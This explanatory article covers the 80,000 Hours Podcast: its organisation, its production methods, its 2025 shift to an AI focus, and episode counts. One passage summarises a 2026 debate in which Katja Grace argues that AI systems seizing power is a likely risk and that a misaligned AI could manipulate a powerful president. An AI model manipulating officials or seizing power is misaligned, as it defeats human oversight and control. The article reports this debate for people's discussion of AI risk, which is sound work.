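# The 80,000 Hours Podcast as a source of AI safety ideas and career advice

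## 80,000 Hours and its podcast

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about large global problems and careers that might help to solve them. 80,000 Hours, a UK-based nonprofit that advises people on careers with large social benefit, has produced it since June 2017. For years its guests discussed topics ranging from factory farming and pandemics to moral philosophy. Artificial intelligence was a topic from the first episode and has since replaced most of the others. By late November 2026, the nonprofit was presenting the podcast to new subscribers simply as a show about AI, with four hosts.

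The people who make the podcast also openly hope to recruit some listeners into AI safety, which covers research, policy and other work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

### The organisation

80,000 Hours grew out of a lecture in February 2011, when Ben Todd and Will MacAskill presented some early ideas about choosing a career. Both were then at Oxford, trying to decide what to do with their own careers, and could find no advice that compared jobs by how much good they did. According to 80,000 Hours, several people in the audience changed their career plans completely, and several asked the two to start an organisation. They did so that July, under the name High Impact Careers, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *80,000 Hours*. A full-time team followed in 2012. The current name comes from multiplying 40 hours a week by 50 weeks a year by 40 years.

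The project is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. MacAskill also co-founded two other EA organizations, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours still considers itself part of the movement, though it aims at a much wider audience.

80,000 Hours' early advice heavily emphasized "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it steered people towards working on the problems directly, especially in research, advocacy and policy. That shift probably made something like the podcast necessary. A banker who donates needs only a list of good charities, but a person who wants to work on pandemics or AI has to learn what the work involves from the people doing it.

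80,000 Hours was a project of Effective Ventures, the charity group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, until 1 April 2025. It now consists of two UK bodies (80,000 Hours, 2025). 80,000 Hours Limited is a nonprofit that runs the podcast and the other services, and 80,000 Hours Foundation is a registered charity that takes donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours said it chose this structure because charity rules would restrict some of its work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company.

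### How it ranks problems and careers

80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would shrink it, and neglectedness is how little effort goes into it now. In the usual formal version the three multiply:

good done per extra worker = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percent of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (percent that one worker adds to the effort)

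The percentages cancel, leaving good done per worker. If 3,000 people work on one problem and 3 million on another, a newcomer adds about 0.03% to the first workforce and 0.00003% to the second. The more crowded problem therefore needs a thousandfold advantage in scale or tractability to be an equally good choice.

These round numbers roughly match the case that 80,000 Hours makes for AI. Its strategy document compares the few thousand people working on the dangers of advanced AI with the millions working on conventional social issues. On scale, 80,000 Hours argues that the worst outcomes include human extinction, or people losing the ability to shape their own future. On tractability, it points out that laws, norms and institutions around AI are still forming. The tractability argument is the weakest of the three because, while head counts are fairly easy to check, nobody has measured how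 much the danger falls when the workforce grows by 1%. Unsettled rules also leave room for influence that may not help.

The organisation describes itself as "cause-neutral", meaning its advice would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. AI has topped its list of pressing problems since 2016, and in early 2025 the organisation narrowed its strategy to focus on AI.

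Two terms for advanced AI come up often on the show and elsewhere. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, one could arrive without the other. A system with serious gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy, and a fully general one might spread slowly. Definitions of AGI also vary. The notes to the first episode described it as a system that could do most or all human tasks, apparently including physical ones, while the current strategy document refers to the most economically valuable cognitive tasks.

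80,000 Hours uses separate criteria for careers. According to Wikipedia's article *80,000 Hours*, it rates a path by its immediate social impact, by how well it prepares a person to have an impact later, and by personal fit. These criteria rest on the idea of a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If a charity hires one applicant and the runner-up would have done the job nearly as well, most of the good done in that job would have happened anyway. The same reasoning applies to the podcast, since a listener who takes a job in AI safety after fifty episodes may have been heading there already.

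### From listener to job

The podcast is one of six services. The figures below come from the review of 2023 to mid-2025 by 80,000 Hours.

| Service | What it offers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Articles on problems and careers, and a career guide | 6.6 million visits in 2024 |
| Podcast | Interviews, and lately essays by the hosts | 45 interviews in 2024 |
| Video | Documentary-style films about AI on a separate channel, AI in Context | 5.1 million views for the first long film by the time of the review |
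| Job board | A selection of vacancies | 5,498 vacancies in 2024 |
| Advising | One-to-one calls about career plans | 1,317 calls in 2024, a year with 9,444 applications |
| Headhunting | Lists of candidates for employers | 491 searches since 2023 |

The first three mainly inform people, and the other three mainly get them into jobs. 80,000 Hours' home page, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, lists three steps: decide which problems to focus on, find and compare jobs that tackle them, and enter the new role. The podcast mainly helps listeners with the first step, then directs them elsewhere for the others.

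The first episode, 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), shows this design. In the 55-minute episode, Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, talked with the host Rob Wiblin about AI policy as a field of work. The notes below it linked to an article on why AI matters, a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy, and an application for personal coaching, so a listener could get from a problem to a type of work to an adviser through one page.

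80,000 Hours now offers newcomers a separate feed of ten episodes on AI, and will also email them one episode a week. The first episodes cover how the technology works and what could go wrong. Near the end, one interview describes dozens of projects that need people, and another, with Todd, covers how to redirect a career towards them.

Few listeners go straight from the podcast to a new career, and the show's makers don't expect them to. In an interview released on 80,000 Hours' second feed, 80k After Hours, the producer Keiran Harris said that the overwhelming majority of the audience listens for entertainment. Some of them, he said, realise after a couple of years that they have heard every episode and that their view of the world has changed, and they consider AI when they next think hard about their careers. Episodes mostly left practical advice to the end. Wiblin said he was content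 to spend half an hour on it even if only six people could use it, because philanthropy rather than advertising funded the show. Harris's account of how a podcast changes careers is plausible, but it describes an effect that is hard to detect, because after two years and a hundred episodes listeners may not be able to say what changed their minds.

The later steps reach fewer people than the first. Advisers held roughly one call for every seven applications in 2024, so most people who want personal advice have to rely on the job board, the articles and their own initiative. Headhunting reaches fewer still. From those 491 searches, 80,000 Hours had learnt of 24 placements in which its list of names made at least some counterfactual difference. The organisation accepts this because it believes that a small number of people account for much of the impact in the most important fields. It looks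 for unusually able and altruistic English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, and also counts the language models these people use as part of its target audience.

The podcast can also have an effect more directly, without listeners changing jobs. Michelle Hutchinson, who took over running it in 2025, has emphasised listeners who already have some influence in their jobs and have to make decisions about AI without a background in the technology. Hutchinson (2025) wrote in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that the team aims to guide the decisions people make in their current roles as well as their decisions about where to work. By that standard, a civil servant who drafts a better rule because of an episode would be a success, but would not be included in a count of vacancies filled.

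### The show and its hosts

Wiblin has attributed the podcast to his own "laziness". He had studied genetics and economics in Australia, worked as an economist for the Australian government and run the Centre for Effective Altruism before he joined 80,000 Hours in 2015 as head of research. His job was to learn about particular global problems, and he found that the only way to learn the most relevant things was to talk to the people working on them. He found it laborious to condense each conversation into an article, and publishing the recordings was less work. The podcast started with little more than a digital recorder.

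Harris joined about 14 episodes in, when Todd, then chief executive, asked him to help. He had been copy-editing for the website and had no experience with podcasts. For several years the two of them were what he called a two-person organisation within the organisation, although the EA Forum's wiki entry *80,000 Hours Podcast* also credits Arden Koehler on some episodes from 2019 and 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists 204 podcast posts by Harris, the latest from November 2024, and he no longer appears among the staff.

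Luisa Rodriguez became the second host. She had worked on cost-effectiveness for charities and government programmes, and then as MacAskill's chief of staff, where she helped with the research for his book *What We Owe the Future*. The show still depended heavily on Wiblin, who managed the team and set its strategy as well as recording episodes. He also led the search for a new board when the organisation left Effective Ventures. Hutchinson took charge of the podcast so that he could focus on hosting. She had previously run the advising service, one of the last steps on the route that starts with the podcast.

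Two more hosts followed in 2026. Zershaaneh Qureshi introduced herself in June in *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast* (Qureshi, 2026), though listeners might already have heard her on the show over the previous six months. She had worked in the water industry for three years, then researched when transformative AI might arrive, and then wrote for 80,000 Hours. Tom Reed came from GovAI, a research group on AI policy, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. An interview he recorded on 29 June introduced him as a new host.

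80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists more than 60 staff, 11 of whom work on the podcast, including the four hosts. In 2020 the whole organisation had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff.

Episodes are harder to count, because it isn't clear which items in the feed should be included. 80,000 Hours gave the number 259 to its November 2026 interview with Julian Gewirtz, a historian and former White House official who works on China, but the feed also carries much besides new interviews. Of the eight newest items in late November, only the Gewirtz conversation was a new interview of the traditional kind. The others were three host monologues (a host arguing a case to camera, with no guest), an edited set of lectures, a repeat, an episode borrowed from another podcast and an announcement.

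### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence about the podcast comes from people who make it, pay for it or belong to the movement around it. 80,000 Hours publishes regular reviews, annual accounts and a list of its own mistakes, all collected under *Our impact and credibility*, and it estimates total listening time across platforms. Wiblin, Harris and Hutchinson have described their methods and aims in interviews and forum posts, where listeners have replied. The episodes are public, most with transcripts, so anyone can check what a guest recommended. Surveys provide some evidence of the podcast's influence. The research group Rethink Priorities surveys people in effective altruism, and Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, has surveyed people drawn to work on global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours also collects listeners' career stories and chooses which to feature.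 Much of the record on conflicts of interest consists of what hosts and guests have disclosed on air or in the episode notes. 80,000 Hours is fairly frank about the slant in its own documents. It warned readers of its 2025 review that keeping the text short had made it more positive, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

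## How the interviews are made and why they are long

The fullest account of how the team makes the show is a long interview that Wiblin and Harris gave to a student podcast at Georgetown University in about 2021. 80,000 Hours then used the interview to launch its second feed. Job adverts from 2025 and 2026 provide more recent information, though they describe the work the employer wants, which may differ from what the team does in practice.

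### How long the episodes are

Most episodes are shorter than the "three, four, five, sometimes more hours" that Harris described. Seven interviews that 80,000 Hours released between 15 May and 11 July 2018 had a median length of about two hours, and only one was longer than 2 hours 20 minutes. A later joke announcement, *New 80,000 Hours feature*, put the catalogue at 146 episodes and over 300 hours, an average of about two hours each.

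MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast 80,000 Hours Podcast* gives running times for three 2024 interviews. The November 2026 listing from 80,000 Hours has chapter marks but no running times, so the 2026 figures below are minimums, based on when the last chapter starts.

| Sample | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven interviews, May to July 2018 | 48 min | 2 h 1 min | 2 h 25 min |
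| Three interviews, June to August 2024 | 1 h 13 min | 2 h 1 min | 3 h 48 min |
| Seven items of all kinds, November 2026 | 13 min | 1 h 43 min | 4 h 22 min |

These samples are too small to show a trend in the average. The 2026 row also mixes formats, since its three shortest items are host monologues and its longest is a repeat from 2025. The one new interview, with Gewirtz, has the median length, so it was probably a little shorter than a typical interview from 2018.

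### The case for length

Wiblin's main argument for long interviews is economic. To interview an author well, a host has to read the book, understand the author's general outlook, agree a time and sort out a microphone. That takes the same effort whether they then talk for 20 minutes or four hours. In symbols:

work per hour of interview = (fixed work ÷ hours of interview) + extra work for each hour

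Suppose, to use invented numbers, that preparing for an interview takes 30 hours and editing takes 10 hours for each hour of conversation. A one-hour interview then takes 40 hours of work. A three-hour interview requires 60, or 20 for each hour of conversation.

Wiblin thinks the third or fourth hour of an interview is often the best, because by then guests have finished the book summary they give on every other show. Harris said that people who have rehearsed 60 minutes of material have to say something new if they must talk for three hours. The team sometimes opened an episode with a guest's existing lecture so that the whole conversation could cover new material.

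*Some reasons why Rob thinks long ... interviews are an unusually good medium*, a listener's summary of Wiblin's views written from memory, also argues that long interviews can follow objections further. Guests nearly always have to explain the basic idea first. With a bit more time they answer the main counterarguments, but they rarely reach the replies to those answers. A single three-hour interview can cover the basics once and move on, instead of going over much the same ground three times in three one-hour interviews.

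According to the same summary, specialists also know a lot that nobody has written up, because writing an idea up well takes much longer than talking about it. Outsiders used to need a private conversation with a specialist to learn it. The listener, who worked as a researcher, had also noticed that interesting ideas kept circulating in discussions and internal drafts without reaching any public document. This is probably the best reason to prefer an interview to an article, and it applies most strongly in young fields, where little has been published.

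Wiblin is less sure of his other reasons. He suspects that people follow a conversation more easily than a lecture because humans evolved to track social relationships, though he called this "pure speculation". He also guesses that the show has a wider cultural effect because tens of thousands of people spend many hours with its way of thinking. He thinks this effect is perhaps more important than the career changes, but said it would be hard to substantiate.

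HugoB, a fan of the show, wrote in *HugoB's quick takes* on the EA Forum that they barely got through a third of each three-hour episode before the next one came out, and would have preferred an hour and a half. A reply quoted Wiblin's analysis of the show's own figures, which found that two-thirds as many people were listening between 3.5 and 4 hours as between 30 minutes and one hour, and that just as many people started longer episodes as shorter ones.

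Those figures are good evidence that the existing audience tolerates long episodes, but much weaker evidence about people outside it. The comparison starts after the first half hour, so it leaves out anyone who gave up early. The data on fourth hours come only from conversations that the team thought worth four hours. The figures also leave out anyone who unsubscribed years ago because of the length. In a survey of radio fans reported in Podnews' *If a podcast is too long, a fifth of listeners never return*, two-thirds of weekly podcast listeners said they went back later to a podcast that was too long for them, and 21% said they never did. That survey wasn't about this show, but it suggests that length drives some people away for good.

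The forum post *Longform's missing mood* argues that a show should regret its length, even when it can't avoid it, and not advertise itself as "unusually in depth". Its reason is that cutting one second from something 100,000 people hear saves them about 28 hours in total. Unlike Wiblin's economics, which counts the producers' time, this argument counts the audience's. By that measure, cutting ten dull minutes from an episode with 10,000 listeners would save almost 1,700 hours, enough to justify a lot of editing. The post admits to picking on 80,000 Hours unfairly, and one commenter thought the show handled the problem well because it publishes organised highlights for people who won't listen to the whole episode.

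Other listeners enjoy the length. In *My top 10 picks from 200 episodes of the 80k podcast*, a fan described an episode of more than three hours about malaria as "flying by". But long interviews are no longer unusual, so Wiblin's claim that the show filled a gap was stronger when he first made it. Slashdot's *Podcasters Ditch Short Episodes in Favor of Four-Hour Conversations* relayed a 2024 Bloomberg newsletter that described a podcast of nearly three hours as no longer "even particularly notable".

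### From topic to release

When Harris ran production, he and Wiblin met at the start of each quarter to choose topics and look for gaps. They were wary of topics in the news because they wanted episodes to stay interesting for one to five years, though they made an exception for COVID-19. They also avoided most politicians, whom Wiblin considered too well trained at evading questions, and people running large institutions, who might lose their jobs over a candid remark. The team noted these people's names and waited for them to resign or retire. At the time, the show had no episode on risks of astronomical suffering because the researchers Harris approached wanted perhaps another year to develop their work.

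Harris called the choice of guest by far the most important step. Editing can fix almost anything except a guest who explains things badly or has little to say. He suggested using the first 20 minutes of a two-hour booking as a test call and then being "quite ruthless".

Regular listeners influence these choices through an advisory group that anyone can join. Members receive a short feedback form a few days after each episode. The team says it reads every response and uses the feedback to choose guests, topics and how to conduct interviews. Because members choose to join, their tastes may differ from those of other listeners. In one two-month period in 2018, the group's three favourite episodes covered the politics of AI, research safety and meat grown from cells, while the three with the most downloads and listening time covered the Fermi paradox, education and voting reform. The group's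 favourite was a 48-minute interview with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, the shortest episode in the 2018 sample above.

The team prepared heavily, and Harris said that they sometimes had five to ten pages of questions left over. Wiblin had learnt to ask about things the guest was likely to know, after seeing new interviewers ask for answers to timeless philosophical problems. Harris advised hosts to write down their first questions before reading a guest's papers, because listeners won't have read those papers. Guests could look through the questions in advance and remove any they disliked.

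Much of this work still fell to the hosts in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025) advertised for people to help find topics and guests, draft questions and promote episodes, so that Wiblin and Rodriguez could spend more time on the episodes themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Producer* (2026), an August advert for a single job that runs from background research to release, described the time of hosts and producers as the biggest limit on output.

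Harris asked guests to pause every couple of minutes so that the host could speak. Wiblin discouraged notes because he found that people start to sound like lecturers as soon as they look at text. Both tried to avoid phrases like "as we said earlier", which make it hard to move sections around. A producer may now sit in and give the host live feedback. Some guests need several sessions. The team sometimes cut 10 to 14 hours of recording down to a two-hour episode, but the interview with the author Cal Newport needed almost no cuts.

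An audio engineer first edited out filler words and false starts. Harris then removed unproductive questions, cut or rearranged whole sections, and moved the most engaging part to the front, even if it came from the third hour. The guest received a transcript and could delete or re-record anything. Video editors now make the cuts, following suggestions from producers and content editors. In its *Expression of interest* notice for contract editors, 80,000 Hours said it wanted people who find making a lot of cuts "satisfying rather than tedious".

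For the release, staff write a title and description, choose a thumbnail, and pick a short clip to play before the introduction. They then watch how the episode performs and may change the thumbnail. According to the 2025 advert, titles and clips should represent the content accurately while maximising engagement with priority audiences, two aims that can easily conflict.

Producing the interviews takes more people than it used to. In about 2021 the team was Wiblin, Harris, an audio engineer and someone who handled transcripts. The credits for the Gewirtz interview list six video editors, two producers and two coordinators.

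### What listeners can find and check

A four-hour conversation is hard to search by listening, but the text published with each episode helps. According to 80,000 Hours' *Selected episodes*, every episode has a full transcript and links to further reading, and visitors can browse the archive by topic. The show also publishes written highlights, with audio versions on its second feed. A listener may still have to search for the part the title describes. For example, in November 2026 the show re-released an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and used to run Coefficient Giving, as "39 specific projects to improve our chances with AGI". Of its 36 chapters, the one about concrete projects starts 77 minutes in and lasts about 20 minutes.

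Spoken claims are harder to check. Wiblin warned that people on podcasts can easily say things without citations, and that he offers "amateur opinions" on subjects he has no expertise in. Harris added that some topics need graphs and data, which audio can't show. Transcripts and links help, but a listener can't tell from a link to further reading which sentence it supports.

Guests also control what listeners hear. Wiblin describes the interviews as collaborations, and accepts that in one sense they are "very softball". He argues that people speak more freely when they know they can delete a remark later, and otherwise weigh every phrase. He also thinks adversarial interviews reveal less than journalists suppose, because a trained guest can dodge any question. He concedes there are good reasons to ask very powerful people hard questions, but thinks his approach might get more out of even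 a president.

This is plausible, but it is only his opinion. Neither he nor Harris compared these interviews with ones in which the guest had no veto, and any gain in candour has to be weighed against what the editing removes. Harris cut answers that didn't really answer the question. This improves the episode, but listeners can't tell whether a question was never asked or the guest couldn't answer it. Harris acknowledged that guests generally sound very smart because the show presents their best views. The editing also weakens one of the arguments for audio, that speech conveys uncertainty through tone and pauses, because the first stage removes many of the hesitations.

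Wiblin pushes back on guests, but usually only once. He found that when he kept arguing, guests repeated themselves, so he states an objection, lets the guest reply and leaves the audience to judge. He knows that some listeners then assume he agrees. The fan who compiled the top ten list didn't think Wiblin went easy on Elie Hassenfeld, the head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, but wished Wiblin had committed himself more to the side he evidently favoured.

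The choice of guests probably matters more than the tone of the questions. Wiblin, an economist with a fairly positive view of markets, regretted not having had more guests who could argue persuasively against them. He found those arguments unconvincing, so he had trouble identifying anyone he expected to be persuasive. The same problem would arise with any view the hosts reject. A friendly interview suits guests whose ideas deserve a full hearing, but the hosts have to decide which guests those are.

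### Video, monologues and debates

The show began as audio, and the team has put video first since late 2024. Simon Monsour, Milo McGuire and Dominic Armstrong are credited as audio engineers on an August 2024 episode in MyPodcastData's list, and as video editors in November 2026. The eight newest items that month all had video. Wiblin's retention figures are for podcast listeners, and video viewers may be less patient.

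By August 2026 the podcast team had become the "studio team". De Santis (2026) mentioned a London studio in a recruitment post for a job that would include devising new formats, sorting through possible guests and evaluating the impact of episodes.

Host monologues depart furthest from the old approach. The three from November 2026 last roughly 13 to 25 minutes and came out three to seven days after recording. The Gewirtz interview came out about seven weeks after recording, and Karnofsky's first appeared after three months. The monologues can therefore respond to the news, something Wiblin used to treat as a warning sign. They suit people who would never start a three-hour interview, but they lack most of what justified the long interviews. In Rodriguez's monologue on a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, the chapter on whether METR could be wrong lasts three minutes,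 and nobody else is there to object. Wiblin had observed that a lecture becomes much easier to follow if a second person just says "uh huh" every minute or two.

Some of the other additions are older than they seem. The show borrowed episodes from other podcasts in 2018 and repeated "classic" interviews over the winter of 2021–22. The ten-episode AI course followed an earlier feed called *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*. Some people objected that the earlier feed's ten episodes left out animal welfare and global development, both popular causes in effective altruism, so the team planned a second feed on ten global problems. The AI feed covers a narrower subject and adds article readings as bonus episodes.

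Debates are new to the show. Wiblin said in about 2021 that it had never held one, partly because of his own "cowardice" about disagreeing with someone in front of a large audience. 80,000 Hours released the first in 2026, between Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They discussed whether people should worry more about AI systems seizing power or about a small group of humans using AI to do so. Grace thought an AI takeover was both more likely and worse, while Davidson thought human power grabs were a comparable risk that deserves far more attention.

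Davidson and Grace both wanted to slow AI development down, but Davidson warned that a badly designed pause could let a president decide which companies may build what. He suggested making the release of new models depend on outside auditors the president can't fire. Grace replied that a misaligned AI could manipulate a president with that much power, so the danger he described also supported her side. Long conversations are supposed to produce exchanges like this, with replies to replies. But both already agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the debate didn't test that premise.

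## The turn towards AI: the 2025 decision and the episode record

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for about nine years before reorganising its work around AI. In March 2025 it announced on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people in effective altruism, that it would put its new effort into "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, but the podcast still covered many subjects, so it had more to change.

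### The argument for the change

The argument started from the staff's view that frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. They called this far from guaranteed, but found it compelling because of the speed of recent progress and the resources flowing into AI development. Five years earlier, most of them would have predicted a much later date.

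They added that advanced AI carried significant risks, that people had done fairly little to reduce them, and that governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for it. They concluded that most of the very best ways to do good through a career now involved AGI, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people act while they could still influence events.

Grave risks and a small workforce were already reasons to rank AI first in 2016, and 80,000 Hours acted on them for years while still covering pandemics, factory farming and global health. The forecast is important to the argument because it added a deadline. With perhaps five years left, any month a researcher spent on nuclear security took scarce time away from AI, and staff admitted they didn't have enough capacity to cover AI safety well.

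The decision affected some services more than others. The job board would still list non-AI vacancies, but with a higher bar, because listing another one takes little away from AI work. Articles and interviews take far more time, so 80,000 Hours planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and told readers not to expect new articles on subjects that had no bearing on AGI. Old articles and episodes would stay online, though the site might promote the articles less. A general career guide went ahead as a book because the text was nearly finished and the organisation already had a publisher.

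Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, which is a looser test than whether it was about AI. An interview on pandemics could pass if AI might help someone cause one. Even an unrelated interview might pass if the guest brought in a large enough audience, though staff listed this as an unsettled question. They also said they didn't think everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

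### How the date moved

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* now refers to AGI "within the next decade" on the organisation's own site, while the forum post still has "by 2030". According to a footnote, the site kept the earlier wording through January 2026. Staff still consider AGI by 2030 plausible, but they now think it is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. They give neither period a probability above 50%.

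In a 2026 article on the same question, 80,000 Hours put the chance of AGI by 2035 at more than 50%. The article gives one author's view, but the two statements fit together. If *p* is the probability that AGI arrives by 2030 and *q* the probability that it arrives between 2030 and 2035, then:

*q* > *p*, both are below 0.5, and *p* + *q* > 0.5

Therefore, *q* is above 25%. But *p* could be 10% or 40%, so a reader can't tell how confident staff still are in the original forecast.

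The later date weakens the case for urgency, but most of the case for focusing on AI still holds. The extra time may even make career advice more useful, since someone who needs several years of training could be ready before AGI if it arrives in 2034, but not if it arrives in 2028.

The revision was also awkwardly timed. Early in 2026 Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but according to 80,000 Hours, opinion was already moving back towards earlier dates by the time he published it.

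### Objections and replies

In reply to the announcement from 80,000 Hours, a forum user called Rocky wrote that the new direction was valuable but that the old organisation should survive too. Rocky argued that it had spent 13 years refining its advice, earning people's trust and building a strong position in search results, and that newer and smaller projects couldn't replace that soon. Rocky would have preferred 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name and keep at least a small version of the broad service.

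Rocky also argued the point from the organisation's own assumptions. If transformative AI is only five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, including those who doubt the forecast. A service that accepted their priorities could help these specialists, but one focused on AI might never reach them.

Cody, a staff member, answered that the team had considered a separate website and might still build one. But a separate website wouldn't settle what to do with the existing site and staff, and the existing site didn't convey how urgent the team thought AI was. He said that nuclear and pandemic work remained in scope where it affected how AI turned out, and that the career guide would still help readers compare problems for themselves. He saw less of a break with the past than Rocky did, because 80,000 Hours had put AI first for years.

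He also conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, "which might even reduce our impact on AI". Someone could share all of 80,000 Hours' beliefs about AI and still think that a broad show would recruit more people to work on it. Whether it would depends on how many of those recruits first came to the show for other topics.

Other forum users objected to how 80,000 Hours had handled the decision. One thought the announcement was too upbeat for news that would hurt people working on global health and animal welfare. Staff apologised for the hurt and said the organisation's purpose was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. The critic replied that it nevertheless brought many people in.

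A student who used 80,000 Hours to introduce newcomers to effective altruism complained that it had neither warned nor consulted the groups that relied on it. With some notice, other careers services could have prepared to fill the gap. Another user doubted that a few months' warning would have done much more than soften the shock. A third thought that effective altruism's institutions had long favoured AI, and was glad that one of them now said so plainly. Giving notice would have been little trouble for 80,000 Hours, so the student's complaint seems fair, though it isn't an argument against the decision itself.

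80,000 Hours staff set a fairly high threshold for reversing course, but named no event, date or measurement that would meet it. They planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was failing. Their examples were new information about where AI was heading, or about their own ability to help. The strategy stayed the same when the forecast moved from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", and an outsider can't tell how much further the forecast would have to move before the strategy changed.

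80,000 Hours would also have protected its reputation by saying clearly in advance when it would change its mind. If AI progress stalled for several years, an adviser that had tied its reputation to AGI without such a condition would lose credibility on other subjects too. In late 2026 a stall looks less likely than it did in March 2025, because progress has sped up.

### Counting AI episodes

Episode titles can show how closely the podcast followed the new strategy and whether it had begun to change earlier. The count below covers only numbered interviews, which leaves out repeats, monologues, compilations and short-notice specials. An interview counts as being about AI if its title refers to AI, particular AI systems or companies, or closely related subjects such as neural networks and digital minds. A two-part interview under one number counts once.

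The titles up to November 2024 come from a list of posts by Harris on the 80,000 Hours site. The 2025 titles come from the show's page on the EA Forum, where 80,000 Hours posts most episodes, and the 2026 titles come from that page and later release lists.

| Year | Interviews counted | Clearly about AI | Share | Share with doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from February) | 16 | 2 | 13% | 19% |
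| 2020 | 22 | 4 | 18% | 18% |
| 2021 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 2022 | 24 | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| 2023 | 33 | 14 | 42% | 45% |
| 2024 (to November) | 34 | 9 | 26% | 32% |
| 2025 | 20 of 21 | 17 | 85% | 85% |
| 2026 (to #259) | 25 of 27 | 21 | 84% | 92% |

The doubtful cases are interviews in which AI, or something close to it, was probably only part of the subject:

- 2019: Helen Toner on emerging technologies and national security
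- 2021: Nina Schick on synthetic media, and Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century
- 2023: the historian Ian Morris on whether an intelligence explosion is coming
- 2024: Lewis Bollard on factory farming and AI's effect on animals, and Ken Goldberg on why robot butlers don't exist yet
- 2026: Todd on updated career advice, and the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world

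Titles probably understate AI's share in the early years, since a wide-ranging conversation can spend an hour on AI under another heading.

Before 2019, AI was also one subject among many. The first interview was about AI policy, but other early episodes covered pandemics (#4), faster social science (#11) and what future generations might condemn (#17).

The share of interviews about AI began to rise two years before the announcement. From 2019 to 2022 it was about one in eight. In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, it more than tripled. It fell part of the way back in 2024, when the show also covered insects, fish, pregnancy, a hypothetical North Korean nuclear attack on the US and the evolution of depression. Classifying the doubtful cases differently doesn't change this pattern. The share was therefore not rising steadily before the 2025 strategy, and AI came to dominate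 the schedule only in 2025.

The announcement can't explain all of the jump, because the first three numbered interviews of 2025 were already about AI. The team often releases interviews weeks or months after recording them, so it probably arranged some of these before March. A change of mind among staff more likely led to both the announcement and the new schedule.

The shares don't show that output also fell, from 34 interviews counted for 2024 to 20 for 2025. The show ran eight more interviews on AI and 22 fewer on everything else. Unnumbered episodes made up part of the difference, including five on OpenAI's attempt to change its non-profit structure. Harris's departure may have been another reason for the fall.

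In a late-2025 update for 80,000 Hours, Hutchinson expected about 80% of episodes to focus on AI for the foreseeable future. The 2025 releases matched that share, with 24 of the 30 on the forum page, including unnumbered ones, being about AI. The exceptions included episodes on British government and American foreign policy, and a chat between Wiblin and Rodriguez about having children. In 2026 the show also covered the war in Ukraine, global health (in a compilation), and mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules that might evade immune systems.

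The older material stayed online, as 80,000 Hours had promised. In July 2026 the archive held 277 episodes, only 90 of them tagged as AI, so a newcomer browsing it would still have found mostly other subjects.

### A new description of the show

The podcast kept its old description for more than a year after the strategy changed. 80,000 Hours still promised "unusually in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems" in February 2026. The same words appeared above an episode released on 20 May in the organisation's listing of the show.

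By early June 80,000 Hours was promoting "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". One listing with the new wording shows chart positions for 3 June. The change most likely came in late May, but it could have come slightly before 20 May because podcast directories sometimes keep old text. The new text also named Qureshi as a third host, so the team probably updated the wording and the list of hosts at the same time.

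Some traces of the old show remain. On its forum page, 80,000 Hours follows the new slogan with an older sentence about guests weighing the case for and against "working on different issues".

### Complaints that the show had become narrow

In comments on Hutchinson's late-2025 update for 80,000 Hours, several listeners objected to the change. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another found non-technical discussion of AI highly repetitive, with little progress on the questions that kept coming up. A listener called Matt had looked for a replacement but found even the closest shows too focused on AI, too short or too irregular.

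Matt's main criticism was that the show had become "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important". The team wanted to influence people with the power to make decisions, and he expected the greatest gains among those with no settled view of AI. He argued that those people would never start listening.

Podcast staff largely accepted the criticism. One had independently begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive that year, and promised to consider the comments when planning 2026. But the same staff member warned that the show probably wouldn't become as interesting to forum readers as it used to be, because the team now had a different idea of how it could do good. In another reply, staff agreed that finding new things to cover was crucial and asked for suggestions.

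The episode lists partly support the complaint about repetition. The five specials on OpenAI's non-profit made up a sixth of the 2025 releases, and they followed an interview on the same subject in November 2024. Ten of the 25 interviews counted for 2026 featured someone who had been on the show before. This limits how many new perspectives a listener hears, though the conversations need not be repetitive, since a returning guest can skip the basics.

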